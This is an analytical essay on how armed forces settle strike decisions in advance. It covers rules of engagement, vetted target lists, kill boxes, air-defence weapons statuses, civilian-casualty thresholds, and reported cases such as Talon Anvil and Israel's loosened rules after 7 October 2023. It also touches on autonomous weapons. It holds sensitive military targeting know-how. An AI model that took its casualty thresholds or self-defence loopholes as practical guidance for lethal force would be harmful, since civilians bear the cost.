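# Advance deliberation in targeting: rules of engagement, pre-approved target lists and kill boxes

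## What does it mean to decide on a strike in advance?

Advance deliberation in targeting means settling the moral, legal and tactical questions about a use of force before the occasion for it arises. Armed forces do this because the occasion often lasts minutes and the questions can take hours. A commander who has already worked out which vehicles the force may attack, with what weapon and on whose authority, can act on a sighting at once, which usually isn't possible otherwise.

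Advance approval is permission to use force that someone gives before an engagement, on stated conditions. An engagement here means a single use of force against a target, from the decision to fire to the impact. Advance approval takes several forms. Rules of engagement are orders that set out when, where, against whom and how troops may use force. An approved target list contains targets that have passed review and that units may strike when ordered. A kill box is a marked block of ground and airspace in which aircraft may attack surface targets without further coordination. Air defence units work under a standing order called a weapons control status, and its most permissive setting is "weapons free".

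*Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018), a legal study that draws on conversations with more than fifty military practitioners, traces modern targeting to the arrival of air power in the First World War. It can now take many months to work out how an oil refinery fits into an enemy's wider system and what bombing the wrong part would do. Ekelhof thinks this work should ideally start in peacetime. A force that skips it may run out of prepared targets within days or weeks of the start of a war, after which it mostly reacts to events.

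### The steps of a strike

The usual American breakdown of a strike comes from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the manual on targeting for all the US services. (The Pentagon approved a successor in April 2026. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, relays a Bloomberg report that the new version opens the way to more use of artificial intelligence in designating targets.) The 2018 manual has six steps:

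1. Find. A sensor picks up something that might be a target, and someone decides whether it deserves a closer look.
2. Fix. Analysts turn more sensors on the object, pin down its location and try for positive identification, which means reasonable certainty that the thing is a lawful target. They also estimate how long it will stay within reach.
3. Track. Operators keep the object in view. If they lose it, they will probably have to repeat the fix, and possibly the find as well.
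4. Target. Staff check the object against the law of war, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list, a list of places such as hospitals and schools that the force may not attack. They choose a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians. A commander with the necessary authority then decides.
5. Engage. The order goes to a crew, who confirm what they are looking at and fire.
6. Assess. Analysts examine the result, and the commander may order another attack.

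NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) has a seventh step, "exploit", between "engage" and "assess". The steps can overlap, and an armed drone with good cameras can complete the first five more or less by itself, with much less coordination.

The steps that need the most human judgement are fix, where someone has to say what the object is, and target, where someone has to decide whether to attack it. But the whole sequence takes place within the fifth phase of a larger six-phase cycle. Before any crew goes looking, commanders have set the aims of the campaign, staff have selected and vetted targets, specialists have matched weapons to them, and a commander has approved the result. For a target approved this way, the Joint Chiefs treat the six steps mainly as a way to confirm earlier decisions, though sometimes to change or cancel them. Ekelhof concludes that people exercise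 control throughout the process, and that people who argue about the moment of weapon release overlook most of it. This seems an accurate description of how Western forces work, but it doesn't show that a judgement made three weeks before a strike is as good as the same judgement made with the target in view.

### Three legal duties

Anyone who plans or carries out an attack has three duties under the law of war, however little time there is. Distinction requires them to aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilian objects or at civilians, except while those civilians take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precautions in attack require them to verify the target, limit harm to civilians as far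 as feasible, and cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions sets out these precautions.

Allies disagree about how sure an attacker must be. NATO's 2021 text includes a presumption that, in case of doubt, an object normally in civilian use is not helping the enemy's military action. The United States entered a reservation because, in its view, customary law contains no such presumption for persons or objects. It softened that position in the 2023 revision of its Law of War Manual. The disagreement matters most when time is short, because doubt is then most likely to remain.

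### Planned and improvised strikes

A planned strike hits a target that staff have reviewed and scheduled beforehand, while an improvised strike hits one found or chosen too late for the normal planning cycle. Military writers call these deliberate and dynamic targeting, terms that replaced "planned" and "immediate" in an earlier revision of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60*.

In *Airstrikes, Civilian Casualties, and the Role of JAGs in the Targeting Process*, Huntley (2022) compares planned and improvised strikes from experience as a US Navy lawyer who advised special operations forces between 2006 and 2016 and sat with the teams that ran improvised strikes. Vetting took weeks or months for planned strikes and hours or sometimes minutes for improvised ones. The legal and military analysis was the same in both, but in an improvised strike the staff had less time for it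 and only the intelligence and weapons already available.

The line between deliberate and dynamic targeting is blurry, because a dynamic strike may follow months of advance thought or almost none. The Joint Chiefs have a category of "on-call" targets, for which staff plan the attack in full but set no time because they don't yet know when the target will turn up. These strikes are planned deliberately but carried out dynamically. Other dynamic strikes are against targets that nobody expected to exist, for which there is no file.

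Militaries also disagree somewhat about how much of the identification can happen early. The Joint Chiefs place positive identification in the fix step, during execution. Italy, in a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine (2016), maintained that only improvised strikes always require identification at that stage. The Italian position is reasonable enough for buildings but harder to defend for vehicles.

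### A launcher that leaves at 14:10

Take an invented case. At 14:00 a drone operator sees what looks like a mobile missile launcher parked beside a road. From past behaviour, analysts expect it to drive off at 14:10. A full review, with each question taken in turn, needs 25 minutes:

| Question | Minutes | Earliest moment anyone can answer it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is this type of launcher a lawful target? | 5 | The day before |
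| Which weapon, and from which aircraft? | 7 | The day before |
| Who may approve the strike, and up to what expected harm to civilians? | 5 | The day before |
| Is this object the launcher? | 4 | 14:00 |
| Who is standing next to it? | 4 | 14:04 |

A staff that begins at 14:00 finishes at 14:25, 15 minutes after the launcher leaves at 14:10. If it did the first 17 minutes of that work the previous day, it finishes at 14:08, and the weapon lands at 14:09 if the order and the flight take one more minute.

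The Joint Chiefs give mobile ballistic missiles as an example of a target that is "known but not located", meaning that the staff know the enemy has them but not where they are. For such targets, the Joint Chiefs write, the key is "performing as much coordination and decision making as possible in advance". The example shows why, and also shows that even with advance work there is little time to spare. Suppose a cloud hides the launcher at 14:05 and the operator picks up a similar vehicle at 14:06. The four-minute identification has to start again, and it ends as the launcher leaves.

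Some judgments made the day before a strike are more reliable than others, and a commander can settle only part of the proportionality judgment in advance. A commander can decide on Monday how much destroying a launcher is worth and how many civilian deaths would be too many, but only someone watching on Tuesday can say how many civilians are there. Even the decisions made on Monday depend on the state of the war. The Joint Chiefs expect a commander to accept more risk to civilians for a quick strike on weapons of mass destruction in a major campaign than in a limited operation.

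The 14:08 answer is also incomplete. Huntley points out that the standard method for estimating civilian harm isn't designed to account for people who unexpectedly pass through the area or for secondary explosions. Both are possible when a launcher is parked by a road with a fuelled missile on top.

### Rules and standards

Louis Kaplow, a Harvard legal scholar, worked out the general form of this trade-off for laws of all kinds in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). He defines a rule as a command whose content the lawmaker fixes before anyone acts, and a standard as one whose content a judge fills in case by case, after the act. "Drive no faster than 50 kilometres an hour" is a rule and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. Rules typically take more work to write, because somebody has to think the cases through. Standards tend to take more work to use, both for the person deciding what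 to do and for the judge afterwards. People are also more likely to follow a rule when they can easily work out what it requires.

In a strike, the time a decision takes matters most, and the setting differs from Kaplow's in one way. A driver can guess what "reasonable" means and leave a court to settle it later, but a crew with a weapon has to decide on the spot what the standard requires. An investigator may revisit that decision six months later, too late to help the people under the weapon. The crew hunting the launcher might receive either of two orders. One allows them to attack any launcher of this type in the valley if no civilian is within 100 metres. The other allows an attack if the military gain justifies the expected harm. They can apply the first by looking and measuring. To apply the second, they have to weigh a missile they know little about against people they can barely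 see, in the few minutes before the launcher drives away.

The drawback of the quick order is that it goes wrong in cases its author didn't think of. Legal scholars call a rule overinclusive when it catches cases it shouldn't and underinclusive when it misses cases it should catch. The 100-metre order is overinclusive because it lets the crew fire on a launcher whose soldiers are driving it to a surrender point. It is also underinclusive because it stops them from firing on a launcher with its missile raised towards a city when a shepherd is 95 metres away, though most commanders would probably judge that attack lawful and urgent.

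Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, separates how finely a command distinguishes between cases from when someone supplies that detail, two things people often confuse. A rule can be simple or detailed. A detailed rule leads to wrong decisions less often, but the crew has to check every exception before it fires. In the launcher case, the crew has one spare minute. If each exception takes thirty seconds to check, there is time for two. With five, the weapon lands at 14:11:30 on an empty road.

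A force can also pair a permissive rule with a person who may still refuse to fire. This helps with the surrendering soldiers and not with the shepherd, because the person can withhold an attack that the rule allows but can't authorise one that it forbids. That asymmetry favours people who might be attacked by mistake. The safeguard depends on the person having enough time, a clear enough view of the target and the authority to refuse.

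### Approving one thing or a kind of thing

Advance approval can be individual or by category. Individual approval covers one identified person, building or object, such as the command post at a particular address. Category approval covers anything that fits a description, such as "enemy tanks in this area". Staff can give either kind weeks ahead, but category approval leaves much more work for later because nobody has yet examined the actual thing that will be hit.

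When a target is approved individually, analysts have already examined it, and someone still has to check that the building is what it was and see who is in or near it. When a category such as tanks is approved, nobody has examined any particular tank. Someone must therefore judge, for each tank, that it fits the description, that nothing about it makes it unlawful to attack, and that the harm around it is acceptable. The approval may not limit how many tanks can be struck. The description also matters a lot. A missile launcher looks like few other things on a road, but "armed man" is a poor description in any district where farmers carry rifles.

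The distinction matters for autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines them in nearly the same way. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the department had cut "human" from the 2012 version's phrase "human operator", but the 2023 version still defines an operator as a person, so the cut changes little. A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, may engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

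Approving a specific group of targets can come close to approving a whole category. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* says the department's examples of a specific group include a particular formation of enemy tanks, while "any armored vehicle" would probably be too broad. The article gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a formation scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt for single tanks that might have belonged to the formation, they are in effect targeting a category, although the commander approved a particular group and nobody changed the order. In 2026 the White House told the Pentagon to review its autonomous weapons directive within 90 days, and the article calls for clarity on cases like this one.

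Some weapons are designed for category approval. Israel's Harpy drone, in service since the early 1990s, detects and attacks enemy radar emitters, and whoever launches it approves an attack on any emitter it finds. The two questions in the launcher example that had to wait until 14:00 still arise when a machine does the searching. Either the software has to resolve them, the commander has to guess the answers at launch, or they go unanswered. Governments still dispute what meaningful human control requires, but whether any such arrangement meets that standard depends largely on what is left to judge after launch.

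Having a crew in the loop doesn't remove the difficulty either. Suppose the strike at 14:09 also kills a boy who was behind the launcher, where the drone's camera couldn't see him. A lawyer had judged the type of vehicle the day before, a commander had set a ceiling on civilian deaths, and the operator had identified the vehicle and seen an empty road. Each of them may have done the job well. One view is that their joint judgement governed the strike about as well as a single careful person with 25 minutes could have, so the advance work preserved control that would otherwise have been lost for lack of time. Another is that each of them decided something smaller than whether to fire at that spot at that moment, and that the procedure only moved responsibility from the operator to people who never saw the road. The dispute over advance deliberation is about which view is closer to the truth,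 and the answer may differ between a single building on a list and a swarm looking for tanks.

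## What do rules of engagement settle before anyone fires?

Rules of engagement are the broadest form of advance approval. They apply before any staff has picked a target, and they bind soldiers who will never see an approved target list. A full set settles whom troops may attack, what must happen first, which weapons they may use and who must give permission. The person holding the weapon decides whatever the rules leave open.

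No commander can authorise what the law of war forbids. Rules of engagement are often much tighter than the law, mostly for political reasons. The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), which the US Army's legal school writes for military lawyers, lists some of them: the danger of provoking an opponent into fighting back, press coverage, and the law of the host country.

### Who writes them and who can change them

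American rules start from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Standing Rules of Engagement* (2005), which the secretary of defense approves and which covers US military operations everywhere outside American territory. Much of it is secret. The four-star commander for each region adds rules, the commander of a particular operation adds more, and so on down the chain of command. Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth’s War with the Rules of Engagement* quotes Mark Martins, a retired general and military lawyer, who counted up to nine levels of additions. The article compares the result to a Russian nesting doll, with each level's rules fitting inside those of the level above.

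Commanders can narrow the rules fairly easily. They may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless someone higher up has restricted or withheld it, so most of what lower commanders add is restriction. In the handbook's example, the regional commander's rules don't limit unobserved indirect fire, meaning artillery that nobody watches land. The commander of the operation is uneasy about this and adds a limit for the troops below. The secretary of defense must be told about any such restriction, presumably because too much local caution can also defeat an approved policy.

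To widen the rules, the commander's staff draft a formal request, which goes up the chain of command until it reaches someone with the power to grant it. Any headquarters on the way can turn it down. The handbook advises lawyers to be especially careful with requests that need approval from the president or the secretary, because those questions have already had a lot of thought. A request is stronger if the unit has a mission the original planners couldn't have foreseen. The process can correct failures of foresight, but it runs through several offices and won't help a patrol that meets an unforeseen case on the road.

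Allies in a coalition differ on what counts as self-defence and on which treaties bind them, so lawyers sometimes compare their national rules to find conflicts. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law publishes a model handbook for this purpose that any country can use.

Front-line troops see only a short version of the rules, usually on a pocket card. The handbook recommends short sentences with few qualifications, and suggests changing the card's colour when the rules change so that nobody carries an old one. It also notes that a soldier in a crisis won't be able to consult the card, so soldiers depend heavily on training. Squads practise at a mock checkpoint where role players move from insults to spitting to knives, and the soldiers have to match their response to the threat.

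### What someone does and what someone is

Most rules of engagement use one of two triggers. The first is conduct. Under the standing rules, US troops may fire in response to a hostile act, meaning an attack or other use of force against them or people they have orders to protect. They may also respond to hostile intent, the threat of imminent force. "Imminent" doesn't necessarily mean immediate, and soldiers of any rank may judge whether a threat meets the test. The handbook describes how units have tried to make that judgement easier. At a well-built checkpoint, drivers meet signs, barriers, lasers and warning shots in turn. If a driver continues past all of them, the soldiers have evidence about the driver's intent that they didn't have when the car first appeared.

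The other trigger is status, which applies once a senior official declares a force hostile. US troops may then attack its members on identification alone. The Department of Defense's *DoD Law of War Manual* (2015) explains that enemy combatants are lawful targets while they eat, play or sleep, and cites a card that the 101st Airborne Division carried into Iraq in 2003. On that card, the correct response to an unarmed enemy soldier who sees you and only stares is to shoot.

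After such a declaration, the soldier no longer asks whether the person is dangerous, because someone far away has answered that for the whole group, perhaps weeks earlier. The soldier still has to judge whether this person belongs to the group, whether they are surrendering or out of the fight through wounds or sickness, and what will happen to anyone nearby, but cannot revisit the declaration when answering these questions. This is probably why only certain officials may make one, and why the standing rules tell them to weigh the intelligence and the political situation first.

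Positive identification is the main check left. The general card for US ground troops in the 2003 invasion, reproduced in Human Rights Watch's *Rules of Engagement for U.S. Military Forces in Iraq*, requires it before any attack. The card's standard is "reasonable certainty", with no percentage attached. A soldier without positive identification has to ask the next commander up for a decision, and that commander usually can't see the target.

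Enemies are easiest to identify when they wear uniforms. Members of armed groups often don't, so the Department of Defense also accepts indirect signs of membership, such as using a group's safe houses, travelling its secret routes or moving with its members in remote places. Status is then judged by conduct, but the conduct doesn't have to be threatening. A farmer who shares a truck with fighters on a mountain road fits at least one of the signs. Someone who has left a group has to show it clearly, which is hard to do to someone watching through a drone.

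### Weapons free, tight and hold

Air defence crews receive an even shorter order, the weapons control status. *Supervise the Implementation of Air Defense Measures*, a US Army training task on the private website Army Study Guide, sets out the three statuses. The last column below applies them to an invented radar picture of ten aircraft, with three identified as friendly, two identified as hostile and five unidentified.

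| Status | What the crew may fire at | Aircraft open to attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons free | Anything not positively identified as friendly | 7 |
| Weapons tight | Only aircraft positively identified as hostile | 2 |
| Weapons hold | Nothing, except in self-defence or on a formal order | 0 |

The weapons control status determines whether the crew or an unidentified pilot bears the risk of doubt. Under weapons tight, the crew may not fire until it recognises the aircraft as an enemy, while under weapons free it may fire unless it recognises the aircraft as a friend. The wording of weapons free would even allow crews to fire on an airliner, so commanders have to rely on other orders and the law to prevent this. The right of self-defence applies whatever the status.

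The U.S. Army's air defence manual, *FM 3-01* (2020), distinguishes positive control, in which someone identifies and tracks aircraft in real time, from procedural control, in which crews act on orders agreed beforehand. Weapons control status is a form of procedural control. The area air defence commander sets the rules of engagement for the whole theatre. Batteries of Patriot, a long-range missile system that also has an automatic mode, normally fire under the control of a higher headquarters. Crews with short-range missiles, or with the guns that shoot down incoming rockets, can't wait for a headquarters to decide. *FM 3-01.44* (2022) lets each of these crews decide whether to fire, to raise the odds of hitting a hostile aircraft as soon as it comes within range.

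### Handing approval down the ranks

Commanders delegate the power to approve attacks on the ground in much the same way. According to the Cato Institute, leaked American rules for Iraq divided expected damage into levels, each with its own approving authority. For example, a captain might approve a strike on a lone vehicle, while one beside apartments would need a general's approval. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025) favours delegating air defence authorities to the lowest practical level, consistent with the rules of engagement.

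Delegation can speed up decisions, and officers lower down often know more about the place. But junior officers have smaller staffs, fewer lawyers and more reason to care about the unit in front of them. A 2018 Joint Staff study examined whether delegation raises civilian deaths. Two New York Times investigations show a narrower problem, that a permission can end up covering far more than its original purpose.

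### Talon Anvil

In December 2021 the Times described Talon Anvil, a secret American cell that ran airstrikes against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. According to The Week's summary of the story, the cell worked around the clock in three shifts, sifting drone footage and reports from Kurdish and Syrian allies. The most senior enlisted soldier on duty from Delta Force, an elite Army unit, had the authority to order a strike, and that soldier was often a sergeant.

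Planned strikes had to pass a series of checks. Strikes in self-defence skipped most of them because troops under fire can't wait. Officials told the Times that the cell avoided the checks by claiming self-defence on numerous missions, even when the targets were far from any fighting, as Stars and Stripes (2021) relays. The wording of the standing rules made this easier than it should have been. Under those rules, a threat can be imminent without being immediate, people of any rank can make that assessment, and the president or the secretary can approve extending the right of self-defence to designated allies. If a fighter driving towards a front line counts as a threat to the allies who hold it, nearly every fighter on a road qualifies. Gary Corn, a US Army colonel, had worried about this blurring in general terms, and his *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?* calls for a recalibration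 of the self-defence rules.

Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the Pentagon and the State Department, told the Times that civilian casualties in Syria rose significantly in each year the cell operated, and ran at ten times the rate of similar operations in Afghanistan. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the self-defence rule, since Syria differed from Afghanistan in other ways, including how few Americans were on the ground to check. Still, at the time, some pilots refused to drop bombs on questionable targets, senior CIA officials complained, and Air Force analysts argued with the cell about what they were seeing.

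General Stephen Townsend, who led the campaign in 2016 and 2017, told the Times that outside groups often failed to vet their allegations properly. He attributed civilian deaths to the misfortunes of war and denied that commanders had been indifferent. *U.S. Strike Cells*, an article from the Lieber Institute, West Point's centre for the law of war, defends American practice and contrasts it with Russia's deliberate attacks on Syrian hospitals and markets. The contrast is fair, but it is irrelevant to whether a sergeant in an office was acting in self-defence.

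### Twenty civilians per strike

In the Israeli case, the leadership itself widened the rules. For *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, Kingsley (2024) and New York Times colleagues interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials. They reported on an order that took effect at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, hours into the Hamas attack. It let mid-ranking officers strike a wide range of military targets while risking up to 20 civilian deaths each time. These included thousands of junior fighters and minor military sites that earlier campaigns had mostly passed over.

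In previous wars with Hamas, according to the Jerusalem Post's account of the same investigation, officers had to conclude that a strike would kill no civilians, and they attacked such men only when they were alone outside. After the order, officers could hit them at home with their families. The military allowed officers to risk more than 100 civilians to strike some senior leaders. Common Dreams reports that an order of 8 October let strikes endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. Dawn, drawing on Reuters, adds that the military removed a cumulative daily limit.

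If every strike used its full allowance of 20, the daily limit of 500 would stop the bombing after 25 strikes. Without that limit, only the number of targets and aircraft limited the total, and the order had just added thousands of targets. In a week with that many targets, officers could easily treat any number under 20 as already approved, even if the figure was meant only as the point above which they had to ask a superior, with each strike below it still needing its own judgement.

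A ceiling's usefulness also depends on the accuracy of the estimates that officers compare with it. JTA's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7* reports that the military used contested methods to assess the risk to civilians and struck with less intelligence than in earlier conflicts. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* cites the group's contribution to the story, a count of 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people. The count fits the timing of the change, but it can't show how many of the strikes would have gone ahead under the old rules.

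The Israeli military acknowledged to the Times that its rules had changed after 7 October, but said its methods had consistently followed the law. It said the war was hardly comparable to others because of the scale of the Hamas attack, the fighters who hid among civilians, and the tunnels under Gaza.

### Judgement or bright lines

In *Obeying Orders* (1999), the American legal scholar Mark Osiel gave probably the fullest argument that better soldiers could make up for loose rules. Many legal systems excuse a soldier for obeying an unlawful order unless its illegality was manifest, meaning obvious to anyone, so that soldiers don't stop to debate orders under fire. Osiel objected that many atrocities don't look manifestly illegal to the soldiers involved, because orders are vague, the facts are unclear, and a superior may only hint. A soldier who has learned to watch only for manifest illegality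 has little reason to think about anything less obvious.

He proposed holding soldiers to a standard of reasonableness instead, and relying more on the military's own ideals of honour. He argued that armies already expect corporals to use initiative in tactics, so they can expect it in matters of law too. On this view, soldiers need practice with hard cases more than a longer list of prohibitions. The Army's mock checkpoints provide some of this practice.

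The first argument for bright-line rules is that they are easier to follow under stress. A frightened 19-year-old can remember "don't fire on anyone who has surrendered" but may not manage to weigh competing considerations. Clear rules also give junior soldiers something to cite when a superior pressures them, and make it easier for a court to establish afterwards what went wrong. Some limits also serve purposes that nobody on the ground can judge, such as avoiding a wider war.

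Experienced soldiers can also lose their good judgement as a group. Just Security draws on a Times investigation of American Special Forces in Afghanistan, in which one former officer recalled breaking rules with "righteousness on my side". The men in his account had plenty of initiative, which is one sense of practical judgement.

Talon Anvil gives some support to each side. The pilots who refused to bomb used the kind of judgement Osiel wanted, and their refusals probably saved lives. But the cell also used its own judgement about what counted as self-defence, and a stricter definition would have left it less room to do so. This suggests setting firm limits on when soldiers may fire, while giving them the freedom to refuse that would have helped in the launcher example.

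### The American changes of 2025 and 2026

Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, wants fewer limits on firing. On 30 September 2025 he told hundreds of generals and admirals that the rules of engagement had been "politically correct and overbearing" and promised "common sense, maximum lethality and authority for warfighters" (transcript in Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Hegseth’s Speech to Generals and Admirals*). On 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, he said there would be "no stupid rules of engagement" (*Hegseth’s 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do*, 2026).

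Hegseth's complaint has some basis. Infantry in Afghanistan generally had to see a hostile act or hostile intent before firing, a much stricter rule than the law requires against enemy fighters, and many of them resented it. Just Security, though critical of Hegseth, accepts that an administration might reasonably choose looser rules for a war of attrition against a major power. His appeal to common sense also sounds a little like Osiel's, but Osiel wanted soldiers' judgement to catch wrongs that the rules miss, while Hegseth wants it to replace restrictions that he thinks lead to deaths and prevent victories.

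Just Security replied that the defense secretary sees the rules as a junior officer does, as a list of things he may not do. From a headquarters' perspective, they also carry national policy and legal duties that apply whatever he thinks of them. Human Rights Watch (2026) was more worried about the context of the remarks, a year in which the department had weakened the posts and mechanisms meant to keep US forces within the laws of war.

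Most of the written rules are secret, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how far they have changed. More than a dozen current and former national security personnel told ProPublica that the administration lowered the level of authorisation for lethal force and broadened the categories of target. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, also reports that in 2025 the Pentagon ended a programme that called for deeper planning before attacks, including live mapping of where civilians were. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, adds that the department scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work.

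The strikes on alleged drug boats, which began in September 2025, show why it matters so much how the targets are classified. Hegseth said in an interview published by the Reagan Foundation that it took "almost a month" to develop the intelligence for the first strike. That intelligence may establish what a boat is carrying, but it can't establish that smugglers are a force the military may attack on sight, a claim that Just Security and many other legal commentators reject.

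The Pentagon counted 153 civilians killed in 2025. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) notes that this excludes everyone who died in the boat strikes. The count also predates the Iran war, so it doesn't include the strike on a school in Minab. The figure can't be used to separate the effect of looser rules from the effect of more bombing. Current and former officials told ProPublica that the abandoned programme would almost certainly have reduced the harm, but nobody can observe what would have happened had it continued.

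In July 2026, *Hegseth “defunded, impeded” efforts to protect civilians, lawmakers say* (Rose, 2026) reported warnings from Congress that the administration was putting American troops in danger and might be breaking the law. In August, *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026) found that senior officers had advised against closing the civilian-protection programme, and that the backlash might bring part of it back. In September, Western allies met at NATO headquarters to discuss protecting civilians in war. *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reported that the United States sent no delegation, although it had co-founded the group.

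## How does a target get approved, and when does the approval expire?

Rules of engagement cover people and objects that nobody has examined yet. For an approved target list, staff build a file on one building, ship or person and send it through reviewers to a commander, who signs it. The American process is unusually well documented because the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) sets out each step, including what reviewers must record.

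### From nomination to the list

Take an invented fuel depot beside a harbour, where analysts think the enemy's navy fills its patrol boats. Any US command, service or agency may nominate it. Staff open an electronic folder with its location, images and function. After that the file goes through these hands:

| Step | Who | What they check | What they record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Review | Staff who didn't build the file | Is the file complete and properly sourced? | A pass, or detailed reasons for sending it back |
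| Vetting | Four intelligence agencies | Is this a fuel depot, and does the navy use it? | One vote per agency, with comments |
| Validation | A senior officer, advised by a lawyer | Would an attack serve the commander's aims and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement? | The decision and any restrictions |
| Ranking | A board drawn from the air, land and sea forces | How much does it matter compared with other targets? | Its place on a prioritised list |
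| Approval | The commander of the whole force | Is this the right list? | The list, approved as it stands or with changes |

The four agencies are the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which studies imagery. They vote only on whether the file is accurate, and others decide whether to attack. An agency can agree, agree with comments, disagree with reasons, or abstain because it knows nothing about the target. If it doesn't answer, staff must tell the validating officer that the vote is missing rather than record it as an abstention.

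None of these votes binds the commander. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) call vetting optional, and recommend it for targets that analysts could easily mistake for something else or that civilians may also use. The agencies couldn't handle every target. Two years earlier, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had written that nobody could overstate the importance of vetting, and that a commander who skipped it might run a significantly higher risk. The two positions are compatible, but someone has to notice which files are doubtful before the agencies see them, so a file that is wrong but looks certain may never reach them.

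A routine vote takes ten working days, and an urgent one takes at most 48 hours. Commands should send about 20 targets at a time and must justify a larger batch or a shorter deadline. They have to say what will happen, and when, if the agencies take longer, and the phrase "operational necessity" isn't enough.

The depot is validated twice, first for planning and later, when an operation is near, for engagement. The Joint Chiefs separate the two because expected civilian harm changes all the time, and they don't want a busy market next door to keep a lawful target out of the plans. So an officer who says that a target "has been validated" may mean only that it was valid for planning.

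The board ranks targets by how much losing them would hurt the enemy. For the depot, it would consider how long the boats could run on the fuel already in their tanks, how fast the enemy could rebuild, and whether another depot could take over. A lawful target can rank near the bottom. If the air force can reach 40 targets tomorrow and the draft list has 60, planners draw a "cut line" under number 40. The line is an estimate, since an urgent target may displace number 35 and a spare aircraft may reach number 43.

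Planners also estimate the harm to civilians, and a high estimate can mean that a more senior official must approve the strike. Gregory McNeal, a law professor at Pepperdine University, studied American targeting using interviews, training material and leaked or released documents. According to his *Guest Post*, a planned US strike in Iraq in about 2005 needed the secretary of defense's approval if staff expected 30 or more civilian casualties. In Afghanistan in about 2010, the threshold was one. A commander could approve strikes below the threshold.

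Before anyone weighs those casualties against the military gain, specialists try to reduce them. They know from tests how far each weapon's blast and fragments reach, so they can choose a 500-pound bomb over a 1,000-pound one, set it to explode underground, or aim for the corner of a room farthest from the neighbours. McNeal cautions that the method depends on knowing who is where. If the fighters and a family have swapped rooms since the last report, a strike aimed at the fighters will kill the family instead.

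### Places the force may not attack, or may attack only on conditions

Two other lists accompany the target list. The no-strike list covers hospitals, schools, religious sites and the embassies of neutral countries. The restricted list holds lawful targets with conditions attached. The Joint Chiefs of Staff cite conditions such as a ban on cluster munitions or a duty to consult a particular agency first. As an example of a restricted target, they give phone towers that the enemy uses but friendly troops also need. For each restriction, staff record what it forbids, who imposed it and why, how long it lasts and who may lift it.

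Countries put places on the no-strike list for different reasons. Germany entered a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (2016), to make clear that some entries rest on policy alone, so attacking one doesn't necessarily break the law. It matters more to civilians that the law protects an unlisted school just as much as a listed one.

A hospital can also lose its protection if the enemy uses it as a barracks or a gun position. It may then move from the no-strike list towards a target list, through the same steps as any other nomination. The lists contain only what someone reported and someone else entered, so they can't show whether a building's use has changed. When American forces probably struck a school in the Iranian town of Minab in 2026, the target database still listed the site as a naval facility.

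### Lists of named people

The procedure for people is similar to the one for depots. McNeal explains in Lawfare's *How to Make A Kill-List* that someone who only occasionally joins in the fighting is a lawful target only while fighting, so there is no use in keeping that person on a list. Lists therefore hold members of organised armed groups. The United States treats membership as enough, but the International Committee of the Red Cross thinks the person must also have a continuous combat role. A group's cook could therefore lawfully be listed under the American view but not under the Red Cross's.

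Membership makes so many people eligible that selection depends mostly on how analysts prioritize them. Analysts use the same measures for people as for refineries and depots. In McNeal's example, killing one of a group's ten bomb makers disrupts the group only briefly because the other nine can do the work, but if a new bomb maker takes years to train, the group stays weaker for years. This is how low-ranking members end up on a list, and why an analyst can make some case against nearly anyone with a skill.

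Near the end of the process, staff reduce the file to a single slide that officials call a "baseball card". Lawfare's *Kill-List Baseball Cards and the Targeting Paper Trail* describes its contents: a photograph, height and weight, rank, family ties, phone number, vehicle, and the intelligence behind the nomination with its source. The official who approves the name can open the full folder, but may well rely on the people who have already checked it. McNeal rejects the criticism that such files go stale. He says analysts update the folders continuously and people who didn't collect the information review it. He is describing what the procedure requires, and the American and allied list in Afghanistan gives some idea of how it worked in practice.

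### The list in Afghanistan

The Joint Prioritized Effects List named people whom the coalition wanted to kill, capture or sometimes only watch. The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush* reports that it had 744 names in September 2010, each with a priority from one, the most important, to four. Of the 44 people listed in Kunar province, one had priority one and more than 80 percent had priority three.

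Der Spiegel's *Germany Gave Names to Secret Taliban Hit List* (2010) gives a much larger figure, up to 3,000, most likely because the file numbers kept rising even as people died, went to prison or were taken off the list. Der Spiegel's *Obama's Lists* (2015) reports that NATO listed number 3,341 in summer 2010, when the list had 669 names, and that a British helicopter crew hunted number 3,673 in February 2011. If NATO numbered people in order, it added at least 332 names in between, or one or two a day.

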